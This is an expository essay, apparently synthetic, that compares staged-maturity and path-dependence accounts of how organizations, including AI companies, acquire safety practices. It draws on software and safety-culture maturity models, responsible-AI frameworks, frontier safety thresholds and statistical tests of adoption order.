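# Do Organizations Acquire Safety Practices in Ordered Stages or Through Path Dependence?

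## What are the two accounts, and what would count as catching up?

Organizations that make or run hazardous things, such as oil terminals or AI models, differ a good deal in how they look for dangers and how they respond to them. Two accounts from the study of organizations try to explain how these practices arise. In the staged-maturity account, an organization moves through ordered levels, from improvised safety work to thorough and routine safety work, and each level depends on the one before. In the path-dependence account, early events have self-reinforcing effects that narrow the organization's later choices, so companies that began differently can stay different. Which account is more accurate affects how much to expect of AI companies that released capable models first and turned to the risks later.

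Larch, an invented company, has released a strong general-purpose model but has no written risk process. Two engineers spent the week before launch trying to make the model misbehave because they thought somebody should. Nobody has decided which tests a model must pass, who may delay a release, or what happens after an incident. Larch's rival, Rowan, had decided all of this before it released a comparable model some months later.

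Someone who believes in staged maturity would place Larch near the bottom and expect it to move up by writing down the tests that the two engineers improvised, then giving someone the job of running them, then starting to learn from the results. In time, Larch would work much as Rowan does. On this view, the late start would delay Larch by some years.

Someone who thinks in terms of path dependence would first ask what the launch led to. Perhaps customers now expect a new model every quarter, and Larch has hired people who are good at meeting that schedule. Each release makes a month's pause for testing more expensive, and Larch may settle into light testing for good. If the first big customer had instead been a hospital group that asked for test records, the same launch might have led Larch to test more and more carefully.

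### The terms

A safety practice is a repeated activity that finds, limits or responds to hazards, such as testing before release or reviewing incidents. The engineers' week does not quite qualify, because nothing makes it likely to happen again. A policy on a website does not qualify either. If Larch published one and its staff carried on as before, Larch would not have gained a practice. This gap between the policy an organization publishes and what its staff do is called decoupling.

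Safety culture means the shared assumptions and habits that shape how people in an organization treat hazards, though researchers still argue over the definition. Goncalves Filho and Waterson, in *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, distinguish it from safety climate, which some researchers treat as the surface of the culture, meaning the attitudes and perceptions that a workforce shows at a given moment. A staff survey at Larch would measure the climate, but seeing the culture would require watching how people responded to something like a bad test result the night before a launch.

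In a staged-maturity model, organizations pass through ordered levels, each depending on the one before. Lardner, Fleming and Joyner (2001), in *Towards a Mature Safety Culture*, give a typical example, written for the oil industry, with five levels: emerging, managing, involving, cooperating and continually improving. An organization moves up by building on the strengths of its present level and removing the weaknesses. Leaving the first level takes commitment from management, the middle steps draw in front-line workers and then the whole staff, and the last step takes consistency and a fight against complacency. Lardner and colleagues compare these changing needs with raising a child, where the help an infant needs is of little use to a young adult. They restrict the model to organizations that already have an adequate safety management system, comply with safety law and no longer have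 mostly technical causes for their accidents. Larch does not yet meet these conditions, so it could not be placed even at the first level.

Path dependence is a process in which early events start self-reinforcing effects that narrow later choices. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch divide it into three phases in *Organizational Path Dependence*. In the first, an organization has a wide range of options, though its history and habits already limit them somewhat. In the second, some decision or accident starts a pattern that rewards repetition, and the pattern becomes dominant and harder to reverse. In the third, called lock-in, the organization keeps the pattern even when better ones are available. These phases come in a fixed order too, but they describe how choices narrow, not which practices an organization ends up with.

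Lock-in may be absolute for a technical standard, but Sydow and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree inside an organization. They compare it to a corridor with some room to move from side to side, because managers can give orders and staff vary in how they carry out a routine.

Path dependence is easily confused with imprinting, the lasting effect of conditions at an organization's founding. According to Sydow and colleagues, an imprint exists fully formed from the beginning, whereas nobody could have foreseen the eventual path. If Larch's founders came from a games studio and brought its custom of repairing faults after release, that custom would be an imprint. A quarterly schedule that arose by chance and then became hard to change would be an example of path dependence. The two can combine, because an imprint may limit the options from which a path starts.

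### What each account predicts

Levie and Lichtenstein (2010), in *A terminal assessment of stages theory*, reduce stage models of business growth to three propositions. Growing organizations show distinct stages, the order of the stages is set in advance, and all organizations develop by the same underlying programme, as members of one species do. Quinn and Cameron (1983), in *Organizational Life Cycles and Shifting Criteria of Effectiveness*, add that the progression is "not easily reversed". Applied to safety practices, these propositions give most of the middle column below. The shared programme implies convergence, because if every company is developing toward the same mature form, a late starter is only at an earlier stage.

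| What to look at | Staged maturity | Path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which practices appear | Much the same in every company | Can differ with each company's early events |
| Skipped levels | None, or none that last | No fixed ladder, so nothing to skip |
| Falling back | Rare | Rare once a pattern has set, good or bad |
| Early and late starters | Grow alike, given time | Can stay different |
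| Cost of changing course | No reason for it to rise with delay | Rises the longer the pattern runs |
| End state | One mature form | Several possible forms |

Some rows separate the accounts better than others. A common order would fit staged maturity, but it is also compatible with path dependence, since companies might all begin with testing because it is the obvious thing to do, and diverge later. A company that skipped a level without any ill effect would be much stronger evidence against the staged account than a common order would be against path dependence.

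Lasting differences between organizations can't settle the question on their own, because a defender of stages can always reply that the organization that is behind is still progressing. Quinn and Cameron compared nine models of how organizations develop and point out that none specifies how long a stage lasts. The prediction that Larch will catch up therefore can't be tested until someone puts a date on it. Three years with no movement would be evidence against a model in which organizations reach a new level every year, but not against one that allows decades.

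The term "path dependence" can also be applied too loosely. Sydow and colleagues object to using it for every difference that has a history, since all organizations bear the marks of their past and the term would then explain nothing. They ask for evidence of self-reinforcement. Without it, changing course may be difficult, but it does not get harder over time. If Larch has never got round to hiring testers, it can hire them next year for about what they would cost today, and the account gives no reason to expect a lasting gap. If its contracts, staff and revenue plan have all grown up around the quarterly release, changing that schedule will be harder next year than it is now. The cost row is therefore the first to check when someone claims lock-in.

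Both accounts can be partly right. Companies might adopt practices in roughly the same order but differ permanently in how far they get. Rowan might reach the upper levels while Larch stalls at the second because the third would mean missing its release dates. There might also be more than one sequence of stages. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger (2011), in *What Makes a Useful Maturity Model?*, relay the criticism that maturity models tend to neglect the possibility that different paths are equally good. In that case, early events would decide which sequence a company follows, and the order of stages would hold only within each sequence.

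Outside force can also produce the pattern that either account predicts. Suppose a new law requires every AI company to test its models before release. Larch and Rowan would soon look more alike, as staged maturity predicts, but Larch would have complied with the law without advancing through any stages. An observer who saw only the convergence would credit the wrong cause. Similarly, two companies under different laws may stay different for decades, as path dependence predicts, without any self-reinforcing process inside either of them.

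Organizations may also relapse. Quinn and Cameron allow for this by analogy with small groups, which can return to an earlier stage when members leave or the leadership changes. Goncalves Filho and Waterson worry that maturity models suggest steady progress towards an optimal state, when people's beliefs about safety may strengthen and weaken over time. Even success can lead to relapse, because managers who see good results may "take their eyes off the ball", as the safety researcher Patrick Hudson puts it in Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017). Frequent relapse would count most against the staged account, which holds that maturity builds on itself. Whether it counts against path dependence depends on what decays. Lock-in would lead one to expect a reform to fade and the old habit to return, but it would not explain why a company lost a sound practice it had followed since its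 founding.

### Description and advice

People use staged models both to describe the order in which organizations develop and to recommend an order to build in, and they do not always notice when they switch between the two. Lardner and colleagues do both within two sentences. They propose that organizations progress through the levels in sequence, then conclude that skipping one is "therefore not advisable". Pöppelbuß and Röglinger write of an "anticipated, desired, or logical" path to maturity, but the three adjectives mean different things. An anticipated path is a forecast, whereas a desired path can be a good goal even if hardly anyone reaches it.

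The claim that organizations acquire safety practices in a set order needs different evidence from the advice that they should. Suppose a survey found that half of all AI companies announce the thresholds at which they would add safeguards before they have any test that could show a threshold has been crossed. That would refute, or at least seriously weaken, the descriptive claim, but not the advice to build the test first, because a threshold nobody can measure will not trigger anything. Refuting the advice would require showing that companies that built in some other order ended up no worse protected, at no greater cost.

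A description can also be well supported and still make bad advice. If every company on record had ignored its hazards until its first serious accident, a sensible adviser still wouldn't tell a new company to do the same. Advice can even make a description come true. Once auditors grade companies against a ladder, companies will tend to adopt practices in the ladder's order, and a researcher who then finds that order may be looking at the auditors' influence.

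The word "descriptive" can mislead here. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger distinguish descriptive, prescriptive and comparative uses of a maturity model, and by "descriptive" they mean assessing an organization's present state. Larch could use a model this way to learn that it has no incident reviews, without believing anything about how organizations in general develop.

### Two measures of catching up

Larch is a late adopter, meaning that it released a hazardous product before it had the matching safety practices. Whether a late adopter has caught up depends on what it is compared with. Sydow and colleagues similarly insist that anyone who calls a locked-in pattern inefficient must state the standard of comparison.

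Catching up with peers means reaching the same level of safety practice as early adopters in the same industry. This is a form of benchmarking, which Pöppelbuß and Röglinger call the comparative use of a maturity model. Catching up with risk means having practices adequate to the hazards of the organization's current products, whatever its competitors do.

The two can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, one point of safety practice keeps one point of hazard in check.

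| | At launch | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan's safety practices | 80 | 80 |
| Larch's safety practices | 40 | 60 |
| Hazard of Larch's products | 60 | 120 |
| Larch's gap with Rowan | 40 | 20 |
| Larch's shortfall against risk | 20 | 60 |

Larch's practices are 50% stronger than they were, and it has halved the gap with its rival, Rowan. Meanwhile, its newer models are more capable and more people rely on them, so the hazard has doubled and the shortfall of Larch's practices against that hazard has tripled. If *s* is Larch's level of practice, *r* is Rowan's and *h* is the hazard of Larch's products, the gap with peers is *r* − *s* and the shortfall against risk is *h* − *s*. The gap shrinks whenever *s* grows by more than *r* does, but the shortfall shrinks only when *s* grows by more than *h* does, and *h* rises with every more capable model that Larch chooses to release.

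Matching Rowan's practices would not have been enough either, because Larch would still have been 40 points short of what its hazard required. If Rowan's products now carry the same hazard as Larch's, Rowan has gone from 20 points above its own requirement to 40 points below it without dropping a single practice. An industry can therefore converge and end up less safe than it began. Larch could also meet its requirement without catching up to Rowan. If it withdrew its models and sold only a spelling corrector with a hazard of 20, it would still trail Rowan by 20 points but would have more practices than it needed.

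Real companies have no such scale. An outsider with enough access can compare what two companies test and how often, and can check whether staff follow the published policy. Adequacy is harder to judge because it also requires an estimate of the hazard, and informed people may disagree widely about that. A company's level on a maturity ladder does not establish adequacy, because it describes the organization, and the same level can be ample for one product and far too low for another.

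## Where does the staged model come from, and how do AI frameworks use it?

Writers on AI governance borrowed the maturity ladder from older fields. Goncalves Filho and Waterson trace its use in safety to Philip Crosby's quality management grid, published in 1979, and to the sociologist Ron Westrum's classification of organizations by how they handle information. The two traditions offer different arguments for the order of the levels.

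### From factory quality to software

Crosby's grid has five stages, which he named uncertainty, awakening, enlightenment, wisdom and certainty. In the first, managers do not think of quality as something they can manage. For each stage, the grid describes their attitude, how the company handles problems and what quality costs as a percentage of sales, among other things. By the last stage, quality management is an essential part of how the company runs.

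Ron Radice and his colleagues at IBM adapted the grid to software under Watts Humphrey's direction. Humphrey took the idea to the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. SEI's *Capability Maturity Model* (1993) was a response to software projects that often ran late and cost twice what their managers had planned. SEI blamed poor management more than poor technology. Some projects in chaotic organizations succeeded, but only because of a few gifted people, and the success ended when those people left. Larch's two engineers, with their improvised week of testing, would be a fair example of the model's lowest level.

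| Level | What the organization has | What goes wrong above this level without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Improvised work that depends on individuals | |
| 2. Repeatable | Basic project management that tracks cost, schedule and functions | Deadline pressure pushes out any engineering process |
| 3. Defined | A standard, documented process that each project adapts | Measurements from different projects mean different things |
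| 4. Managed | Detailed measurements of the process and the product | Nobody can tell whether a change has helped |
| 5. Optimizing | Continual improvement, using measurements and trials | |

The right-hand column gives the reasons for the order, and the step from level 4 to level 5 is the clearest example. Suppose each of a company's releases has between 20 and 60 serious faults, for reasons nobody understands. The company tries a new review method, and the next release has 35. The method may have worked, or 35 may just be normal variation. Until the company has narrowed the usual range, it can't learn much from its experiments, and SEI warns that decisions may "degenerate into religious wars".

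SEI calls skipping a level "counterproductive", but it accepts that organizations can use some practices from higher levels early. An organization at level 1 or 2 may benefit from peer reviews, which belong to level 3, or from piloting new technology, which belongs to level 5. SEI also notes that advisers often tell level 1 organizations to set up a process group, a feature of level 3, to help them reach level 2. But SEI expects practices without a foundation to fail under stress, so such an organization cannot rely on them. Peer reviews, for example, are fully effective only if people keep holding them when a project is in trouble.

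A start-up that runs an advanced safety test therefore contradicts the software model only if it keeps running the test through a bad month. A list of the company's practices would not show an outsider whether it had.

By 1993, SEI had several years of experience with applying the model, but it had so few examples of levels 4 and 5 that it defined them largely by analogy with other industries. It had also written the detailed practices with large government contracts in mind, and asked users elsewhere to apply judgment. SEI listed comparing the risks of different contractors before awarding business as one use of the model. That gave software companies a commercial reason to adopt practices in SEI's order, whether or not they would have done so otherwise.

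Unlike many stage models, SEI's includes estimates of how long each step takes. SEI wrote that moving from level 1 to level 2 can take several years and that each later step usually takes about two. If "several" means three, going from level 1 to level 5 takes about nine years.

### From information to the safety ladder

Westrum's classification, which dates from around 1990, divides organizations into three types. They differ in how they would respond if an engineer found a serious flaw in a product the night before its launch. A pathological organization, where personal power comes first, punishes the engineer and covers up the flaw. In a bureaucratic organization, where rules and departments come first, managers tolerate the engineer but may not act on the warning if the flaw is another department's responsibility. A generative organization, where the work comes first, trains people to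 report such problems and investigates when they do.

None of the three descriptions requires an organization to pass from one type to another. In their 2025 review, *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, Curti, Gallo and colleagues note that Westrum did not speak of maturity levels, though they count his classification as an early maturity model.

Patrick Hudson, a psychologist then at Leiden University, developed the types into a ladder. In *Safety Culture*, a paper he gave in December 1999, he renamed the bureaucratic type "calculative" and described two more, reactive and proactive, that had come out of work with the oil and gas industry. The middle column of the table below draws on two Energy Institute guides to the ladder, *Understanding your HSE culture* (HSE stands for health, safety and environment) and *What is safety culture?*. The right-hand column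 comes from Hudson's more detailed descriptions.

| Level | How people treat safety | Written procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | They mostly care about not getting caught | People rely on experience |
| Reactive | They take it seriously after something has gone wrong | Rewritten after an accident to prevent the same one |
| Calculative | They collect data and run many audits, not always to proven effect | Many, with few checks on whether anyone uses them |
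| Proactive | They try to prevent what might go wrong next | Rewritten by the workforce |
| Generative | They expect errors and use failure to improve, not to blame | Few, and built into training |

Hudson's main argument for the order is that each culture contains parts of the one before. A proactive organization uses systems typical of a calculative one, so a reactive organization cannot become proactive without building those systems first. He wrote only that this "appears logical, at least", and thought a jump from pathological to calculative "probably" impossible. He had studied oil and gas companies, but the paper has no records of companies passing through the five levels in order. His argument therefore depends on the definitions of the levels being right. If a company could anticipate hazards without extensive audits and statistics, it would have skipped a level.

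Hudson gives some reason to think this possible. He expected organizations in the later steps to drop things that had got them that far, such as specialized safety staff and extensive management systems. A company following SEI's model keeps what it built at the lower levels, whereas one following Hudson's later discards some of what it built at the calculative level, so some companies may not need to build those parts at all. He also thought the most advanced cultures were probably easier for small organizations to attain, because large ones become bureaucratic unless they work against it.

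Hudson also departs from the usual staged account, in which every organization ends in the same mature form. He expected organizations at the calculative stage, in the middle, to be very similar whatever their tasks, and those at the generative stage, at the top, to differ because each arranges itself around its own work. Companies would therefore become more alike as they approached the middle stage and less alike after it. Two AI companies with different safety practices might both be well below the middle stage or both well above it.

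The ladder has been influential. Hudson and Hudson (2021), in *Safety Culture Stories*, still present it as a sequence of five cultures. Curti and colleagues found twelve studies from 2021 to early 2024 that built new safety culture maturity models, and six of them started from Hudson's.

### The Bradley Curve and Fleming's model

The chemical company DuPont introduced its Bradley Curve in 1995, before Hudson's ladder, and many researchers count it as the first maturity model for safety culture. Its four stages differ in who takes responsibility for safety. In the reactive stage nobody does, because people put accidents down to luck. In the dependent stage people follow rules made by others, in the independent stage they look after themselves, and in the interdependent stage they look after one another. dss+, the consultancy that sells the curve to clients, says that incidents fall as companies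 advance through the stages. That would be a reason to advance, but it isn't evidence that every company has to go through the stages in this order.

Mark Fleming examined the Bradley Curve when he developed a five-level model for the British offshore oil industry, and he took the idea of maturity levels from SEI. He later described the model with Lardner and Joyner. The British rail safety body RSSB says in its *Safety Culture ToolKit* that the "managing" level should come before "involving" because managers must first commit themselves to safety and understand why they need front-line staff. One might add that managers who ask for suggestions before then will probably ignore them, and staff will stop offering any.

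Lardner and colleagues report that the same programme for improving behaviour had succeeded at one industrial site and failed at a technically similar site in the same organization. They think the programme suited only one of the sites because the two differed in maturity. That is plausible, but a better manager at one site or recent job losses at the other could also explain the different results.

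Their trial of the model shows how assessors arrive at a level. At a BP oil terminal in Scotland in late 2000, about 75 employees and contractors, three quarters of the workforce, rated the site in two-hour workshops. Most of the ten elements, such as trust between managers and staff, were rated at level 3 and moving toward level 4. The craft and marine teams rated the site lower than other groups did. Three months later, staff had built their own system for reporting near misses and were filing about three reports a day.

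The workshops seem to have helped, although the evidence comes from the site's manager, who co-wrote the paper. They don't show whether the terminal went through levels 1 and 2 before reaching level 3. Because the teams disagreed, even its current level depended on which team the assessors asked. Few safety culture models have had a proper validation study.

### Microsoft's model

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) is a staged model for "responsible AI", a broad term for building and using AI in ways that limit harm. It sets out 24 dimensions, such as accountability and risk measurement, each with five levels from "latent" to "leading". Teams and senior leaders place themselves on every dimension and compare their answers. Disagreement between them suggests room for improvement.

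Vorvoreanu and colleagues advise against adding the results into an overall score, because the dimensions differ in importance and depend on one another. A company at level 5 for its software tools has achieved less than one at level 5 for leadership and culture. They arrange the dimensions as a pyramid, with the organization's foundations at the bottom, the approach of its teams in the middle, and the work of finding, measuring and reducing risks at the top. The model therefore contains two orders, because a team climbs through the levels of each dimension and its progress in the upper parts of the pyramid depends on progress lower down.

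In the model, an organization has to meet all the criteria of one level before it moves to the next. The early steps are the hardest, because leaving levels 1 and 2 can mean creating processes from nothing, while later steps may only require formalizing or connecting existing ones. SEI also estimates that the early steps take longer. This is discouraging for late adopters, who have to start with the hardest steps.

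The evidence for Microsoft's order comes from more than 80 hours of interviews and focus groups with about 90 specialists and practitioners. In the first round, the researchers asked people to describe practices they had seen or carried out and to say which they thought were more or less mature. In the second round, internal experts helped turn the answers into levels. When Microsoft published the model in May 2023, it had not yet begun the trials with its own teams.

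This is decent evidence of what practitioners regard as mature, but not of the order in which organizations acquire the practices. Musicians could agree on which pieces are hardest without having learned them in that order. Vorvoreanu and colleagues do not really claim otherwise, since they say the model describes an ideal and not the present state of the field. They add that level 5 may not suit every organization. The rule against skipping is therefore advice, supported mostly by the judgment of the people they interviewed.

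### A model without a fixed route

Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, object to this kind of rule. They think several routes to good AI governance may be legitimate, and that existing models tend to describe the route of a large corporation. In small companies, concern about responsible innovation usually starts with the founder, so top management's support comes first. In some models, a company writes policies and then carries them out, but a small company may do the work for years before anyone writes it down. One start-up told the researchers it feared a poor score for this reason. By the definitions used here, that start-up could have safety practices without a policy, which is better than having a policy without the practices.

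They give Microsoft's model as an example of one that puts senior support last. This appears to conflict with the pyramid, which has senior leaders' decisions at its base, though a company could in principle begin with leadership and still take a long time to reach the top level of leadership support.

Dotan and colleagues' own model is a questionnaire based on the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework has four parts, which cover identifying risks ("map"), assessing them ("measure"), acting on them ("manage"), and organizing this work across the company ("govern"). Dotan and colleagues turned it into 60 statements about concrete actions, such as regularly evaluating and documenting security problems, and grouped them under nine topics. An assessor can score every statement or only the topics, and leaves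 out those that do not yet apply to the company's systems.

Each score runs from 1 to 5 and combines three ratings. The assessor rates how much of the relevant guidance the company covers, how robust the activity is (for example, whether it is regular, well funded and done by trained people), and how wide a range of people contribute to it. A low rating is worth one point, a medium rating two and a high rating three.

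| Total points | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose Larch now tests every model for security flaws, with trained staff and a proper budget, but only sometimes tests for bias and consults nobody outside the company. It gets three points for robustness, two for coverage and one for the range of contributors, for a total of six points and a score of 3. A company that is middling on all three also gets six points and a 3. Quite different organizations can therefore get the same score, even though the scores look like successive stages.

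This model sets no fixed order, so a company can reach a 4 without passing through a 3, or do well on "measure" before it does well on "govern". Dotan and colleagues expect large corporations to start with strong governance and then move to the practical work, and smaller ones to start with the practical work and add governance later. They regard strong governance with weak results elsewhere as a possible sign of "ethics washing", a form of decoupling.

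The evidence behind the model is thin, as Dotan and colleagues more or less admit. They tested it in consultations and dry runs with people they could easily reach, including start-up leaders, investors and some of the NIST staff who had worked on the framework. They expect different assessors to give widely different scores. These trials cannot show that AI companies follow many routes, just as Microsoft's interviews cannot show that they follow one. Dotan and colleagues rely instead on an argument from research on small firms and a complaint from a start-up. I think that is enough to doubt a universal order, but not to replace it with two.

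They also cite figures from earlier work on public disclosures by large companies in 2022. Some 76% reported AI ethics commitments, specialist staff or public advocacy, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. Figures from a single year can't show whether these companies were moving from policies to practices or whether most of them had stopped at policies. Companies may also do things they do not disclose.

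Dotan and colleagues say that NIST did not intend its AI framework as guidance on how organizations might evolve toward the practices it recommends, and the framework had no maturity model when they wrote. NIST's guidance on cybersecurity and privacy does have four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", which look very much like maturity levels. But organizations are supposed to choose the tier that suits their goals, and need not aim for the top. Any maturity levels used to rate an AI company against the AI framework therefore come from outside it.

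According to the RAI Institute's *Our Responsible AI Maturity Model*, an organization's age is a poor guide to its maturity level. The institute, a non-profit that provides assessments to its members, has five stages, from "aware" to "transformative". It says that start-ups can reach high levels while some large, established companies remain at early ones, depending on factors such as executive support, history and culture. It gives no figures, but Hudson's remark about small organizations is consistent with this claim. If the claim is true, a staged account has to explain how the start-ups reached high levels. They may have moved through the lower levels quickly, or their founders may have begun with advanced practices, in which case the lower levels were never necessary for them.

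### Levels of danger

Frontier safety frameworks are policies in which AI companies link dangerous model capabilities to tests and safeguards. They also tend to have steps, which some companies number, but these steps rank models rather than organizations.

A company writing an AI safety framework first chooses the hazards that worry it most, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each hazard, it sets a threshold, defined by the capabilities a model would need before the danger became serious. It then picks tests to show whether a new model has reached the threshold or is close to it, and commits to safeguards for any model that reaches it. Some safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help, and others protect the model from theft. A thorough framework also covers what the company will do if the safeguards are not ready, which may mean holding back the release or pausing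 development.

Anthropic loosely modelled the numbered levels in its first framework on laboratory biosafety levels. A laboratory that wants to work with a dangerous virus needs the right airlocks and filters when the virus arrives, even if the laboratory is new or has only just got its record-keeping in order. Similarly, an AI company must have safeguards in place when its model reaches a threshold, however mature the company is.

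The two kinds of level are easy to confuse because both are often small numbers that rise over time. On a maturity ladder, a higher number means the organization has improved. In a frontier safety framework, it means the model has become more dangerous and the company must protect against it more strongly. If Larch announces that it has "moved to level 3" under such a framework, a customer who knows only maturity models may be wrongly reassured.

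A high maturity score is also no substitute for a safeguard. Dotan and colleagues deliberately score a company's processes, not how well those processes reduce harm. Larch could get a 5 on every statement and still have a model for which nobody has invented an adequate safeguard.

The most harmful confusion is probably about time. Advice to climb one level at a time is sensible for a company whose hazards stay the same. But if Larch's next model will cross a threshold in a year, Larch could use the same advice to excuse releasing it with whatever protection its present level allows. Larch could instead install the required safeguard at once, as SEI allows for single practices, but it still couldn't ignore the levels altogether. If SEI is right, a safeguard without good management behind it is likely to fail when a deadline approaches.

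A company can use the two kinds of level together. The threshold sets the date by which the safeguard must work, and the maturity model gives a rough idea of how long the company needs to make it dependable. If the threshold is *t* years away and the foundations take *b* years to build, Larch has to start within *t* − *b* years. By SEI's estimates, going from level 1 to level 3 takes about five years. Those estimates are for software companies of the early 1990s, and an AI company with money and a narrow goal might well be faster. But if five years is roughly right and the threshold is one year away, Larch should have started four years ago and can now only choose whether to hold back the model.

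## Do safety practices appear in a fixed order when measured?

The order of levels in staged models comes mostly from expert judgement. Checking that order requires data on which practices organizations have and, ideally, when they adopted each one. Researchers have collected adoption dates for management systems in start-ups, but such dates are scarce for safety practices. Most studies instead use data from a single point in time to test whether the mix of practices across many organizations is consistent with a common order.

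### Two tests of order

Louis Guttman, an American social scientist, devised the simplest test for a fixed order in the 1940s. If every firm adopts practices in the same order, you can work out which practices a firm has from how many it has. A firm with two practices must have the first two. The table below shows five invented firms and four practices, with the most common practice on the left.

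| Firm | Tests before release | Incident reports | Trend analysis | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beech | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cedar | Yes | No | No | No |
| Elm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fir | No | Yes | No | No |

Fir has one practice, so it ought to be testing before release. It collects incident reports instead. That makes two errors, because Fir lacks a practice it should have and has one it shouldn't. Guttman's measure, called reproducibility, is the share of the table that the order gets right:

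reproducibility = 1 − errors / responses = 1 − 2/20 = 0.90

By convention, 0.90 is just high enough for the practices to count as a scale, but this threshold is lenient. Guessing "yes" for the two practices that most of these firms have and "no" for the other two, without assuming any order, would be right 14 times out of 20. The order therefore raises the score only from 0.70 to 0.90. If nearly every firm had the first two practices and hardly any had the others, guessing alone could reach 0.90.

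The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch later developed a more forgiving model for school tests, in which a weak pupil sometimes gets a hard question right. Applied to firms, it gives each firm a level, *a*, and each practice a difficulty, *b*. The probability that the firm has the practice is

P = exp(*a* − *b*) / (1 + exp(*a* − *b*))

The probability is 50% when the firm's level equals the practice's difficulty, 73% when the firm is one unit above it, and 27% when the firm is one unit below.

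If a firm is at level 1, incident reports have a difficulty of 0 and outside audits have a difficulty of 2, the Rasch model gives the firm a 53% chance of having the reports without the audits and a 7% chance of having the audits without the reports. The first outcome is about 7.4 times as likely as the second. That ratio is exp(2 − 0), which doesn't depend on the firm's level, so it is the same for weak and strong firms. In this sense, firms can share an order in the Rasch model even though some of them depart from it.

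### The measured order of software practices

*Measuring Software Engineering Evolution* (Dekleva and Drehmer, 1997) applied the Rasch model to the practices in an early version of SEI's software model, using data from a study of software maintenance. The answers fitted the Rasch model, which partly supports treating maturity as a single quantity that an organization can have more or less of.

Practices could lie on a single scale even if SEI had put them in the wrong order. *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) describes an analysis that appears to be an earlier round of the same work. The researchers who did that analysis called SEI's order "arbitrary" and "unsupported", and derived new levels from the data. The table below groups the 22 practices in the first five new levels by the level SEI had assigned them. SEI's level 1 is a starting point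 and has no practices.

| Measured level | From SEI's level 2 | From SEI's level 3 | From SEI's level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

"Arbitrary" seems too harsh, because SEI's experts had a fair idea of which practices were common and which were rare. Among these 22 practices, both orders place 126 pairs on different levels, and in 102 of those pairs, about four in five, the same practice comes first in both orders.

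The disagreements between SEI's order and the measured order matter more for the theory. SEI put design and code reviews at level 3, but in the measured order they belong at the very bottom. A method for introducing new technology moves down from level 4 to level 2, and formal estimates of program size, which SEI considered basic, move up from level 2 to level 3. SEI wanted project management in place first, yet more organizations reviewed their code than had a formal scheduling procedure. The questionnaire can't show whether organizations would have kept doing those reviews when a project was in trouble.

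El Emam and Goldenson also point out that the analysis included unsuccessful organizations, so the measured order could just as well be a path to failure. They conclude that nobody had systematic evidence of the order in which successful organizations improve, and that managers should treat the official path "as a suggestion rather than as gospel". This concession is notable because Goldenson worked at SEI.

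They also mention an unpublished study that supports the staged account. The organizations in it seemed to follow the order set out in ISO/IEC 15504, an international standard for assessing software processes. But those organizations were taking part in trials of the standard, and their assessors knew what order to expect, so the standard may have produced the result.

An older stage model fared worse. In the early 1970s, Richard Nolan saw an S-shaped curve in the computing budgets of each of three firms and divided it into four stages of growth. Textbooks taught the stages as established fact. El Emam and Goldenson quote a later review of the evidence, which found that the signs of maturity "do not reliably move together" and sometimes moved in opposite directions. This is a serious problem for any stage model, because each level combines many practices. If a company's planning improves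 while its cost control gets worse, there is no sensible way to say which stage it has reached.

More recent evidence comes from agile development, a family of methods for building software in short cycles. Several agile maturity models prescribe an order for adding practices. Nurdiani, Börstler and colleagues (2019) reported in *Understanding the order of agile practice introduction* that no empirical study had yet checked whether that order was relevant in industry. For *Usage, Retention, and Abandonment of Agile Practices* (2019), the same researchers surveyed 51 people and interviewed 11 practitioners. Each of the 17 practices they asked about had been abandoned by at least one person. Respondents regarded their adoption of agile methods as a success whether or not they had dropped any practices.

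That counts against the idea that a team matures only by adding practices, though people may overrate their own success. Nurdiani and colleagues also suggest that some teams may have given up a practice because they introduced it before they had what it depended on, which would fit the idea of ordered stages.

### Order without prerequisites

Even a perfectly regular order would not show that organizations pass through stages. Suppose that each year a firm without practice A has a 50% chance of adopting it, and a firm without practice B has a 10% chance of adopting that, perhaps because A is cheaper or more obviously useful. Most firms that start without either practice would adopt A first, even though adopting one does not affect the chance of adopting the other.

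In any year that a firm begins with neither practice, it has a 45% chance of adopting only A (0.5 × 0.9), a 5% chance of adopting only B (0.5 × 0.1) and a 5% chance of adopting both. Otherwise it faces the same chances the next year. Dividing each figure by their total of 55% shows that A comes first in 82% of firms, B comes first in 9%, and the remaining 9% adopt both in the same year.

A researcher who surveyed the firms once, after three years, would find A in 88% of them and B in 27%. Only about 3% would have B without A. Guttman's reproducibility would be 0.97, well above the usual threshold, even though no practice in this industry depends on any other.

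Some practices have true prerequisites. A company can't analyse trends in its incidents until somebody reports them. The measured software order contains several pairs like this. For example, tracking the problems found in code reviews until someone has fixed them comes two levels above the reviews themselves, and it could hardly have come below them. So part of the common order follows from what the practices are. But a staged model goes further and claims that a whole group of practices, such as cost estimates and schedules, has to be in place before another group will work, even though code reviews don't logically depend on cost estimates.

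A good fit to the Rasch model may even be slight evidence against prerequisites. The model assumes that once you know a firm's level, knowing whether it has one practice doesn't help you predict whether it has another. A strict prerequisite violates this assumption, because a firm without incident reports can't analyse their trends, however high its level. If software practices had many strict prerequisites, they should fit the model badly. But a few violations among many practices might be too small to detect.

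A better test would compare firms that have A with firms that don't, and measure how quickly each group adopts B. In the invented example, the rate is 10% a year in both groups. If A were a strict prerequisite, the rate without A would be zero. If firms without A adopt B, but more slowly than firms with A, the result is hard to interpret, because an energetic safety manager might bring in both practices without either making the other easier to adopt.

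SEI's version of the claim, that B adopted before A fails only under pressure, is even harder to test. A researcher would need to find companies that already have B, wait for a bad quarter, and see whether the companies that also had A were more likely to keep B.

### Tests of the safety culture models

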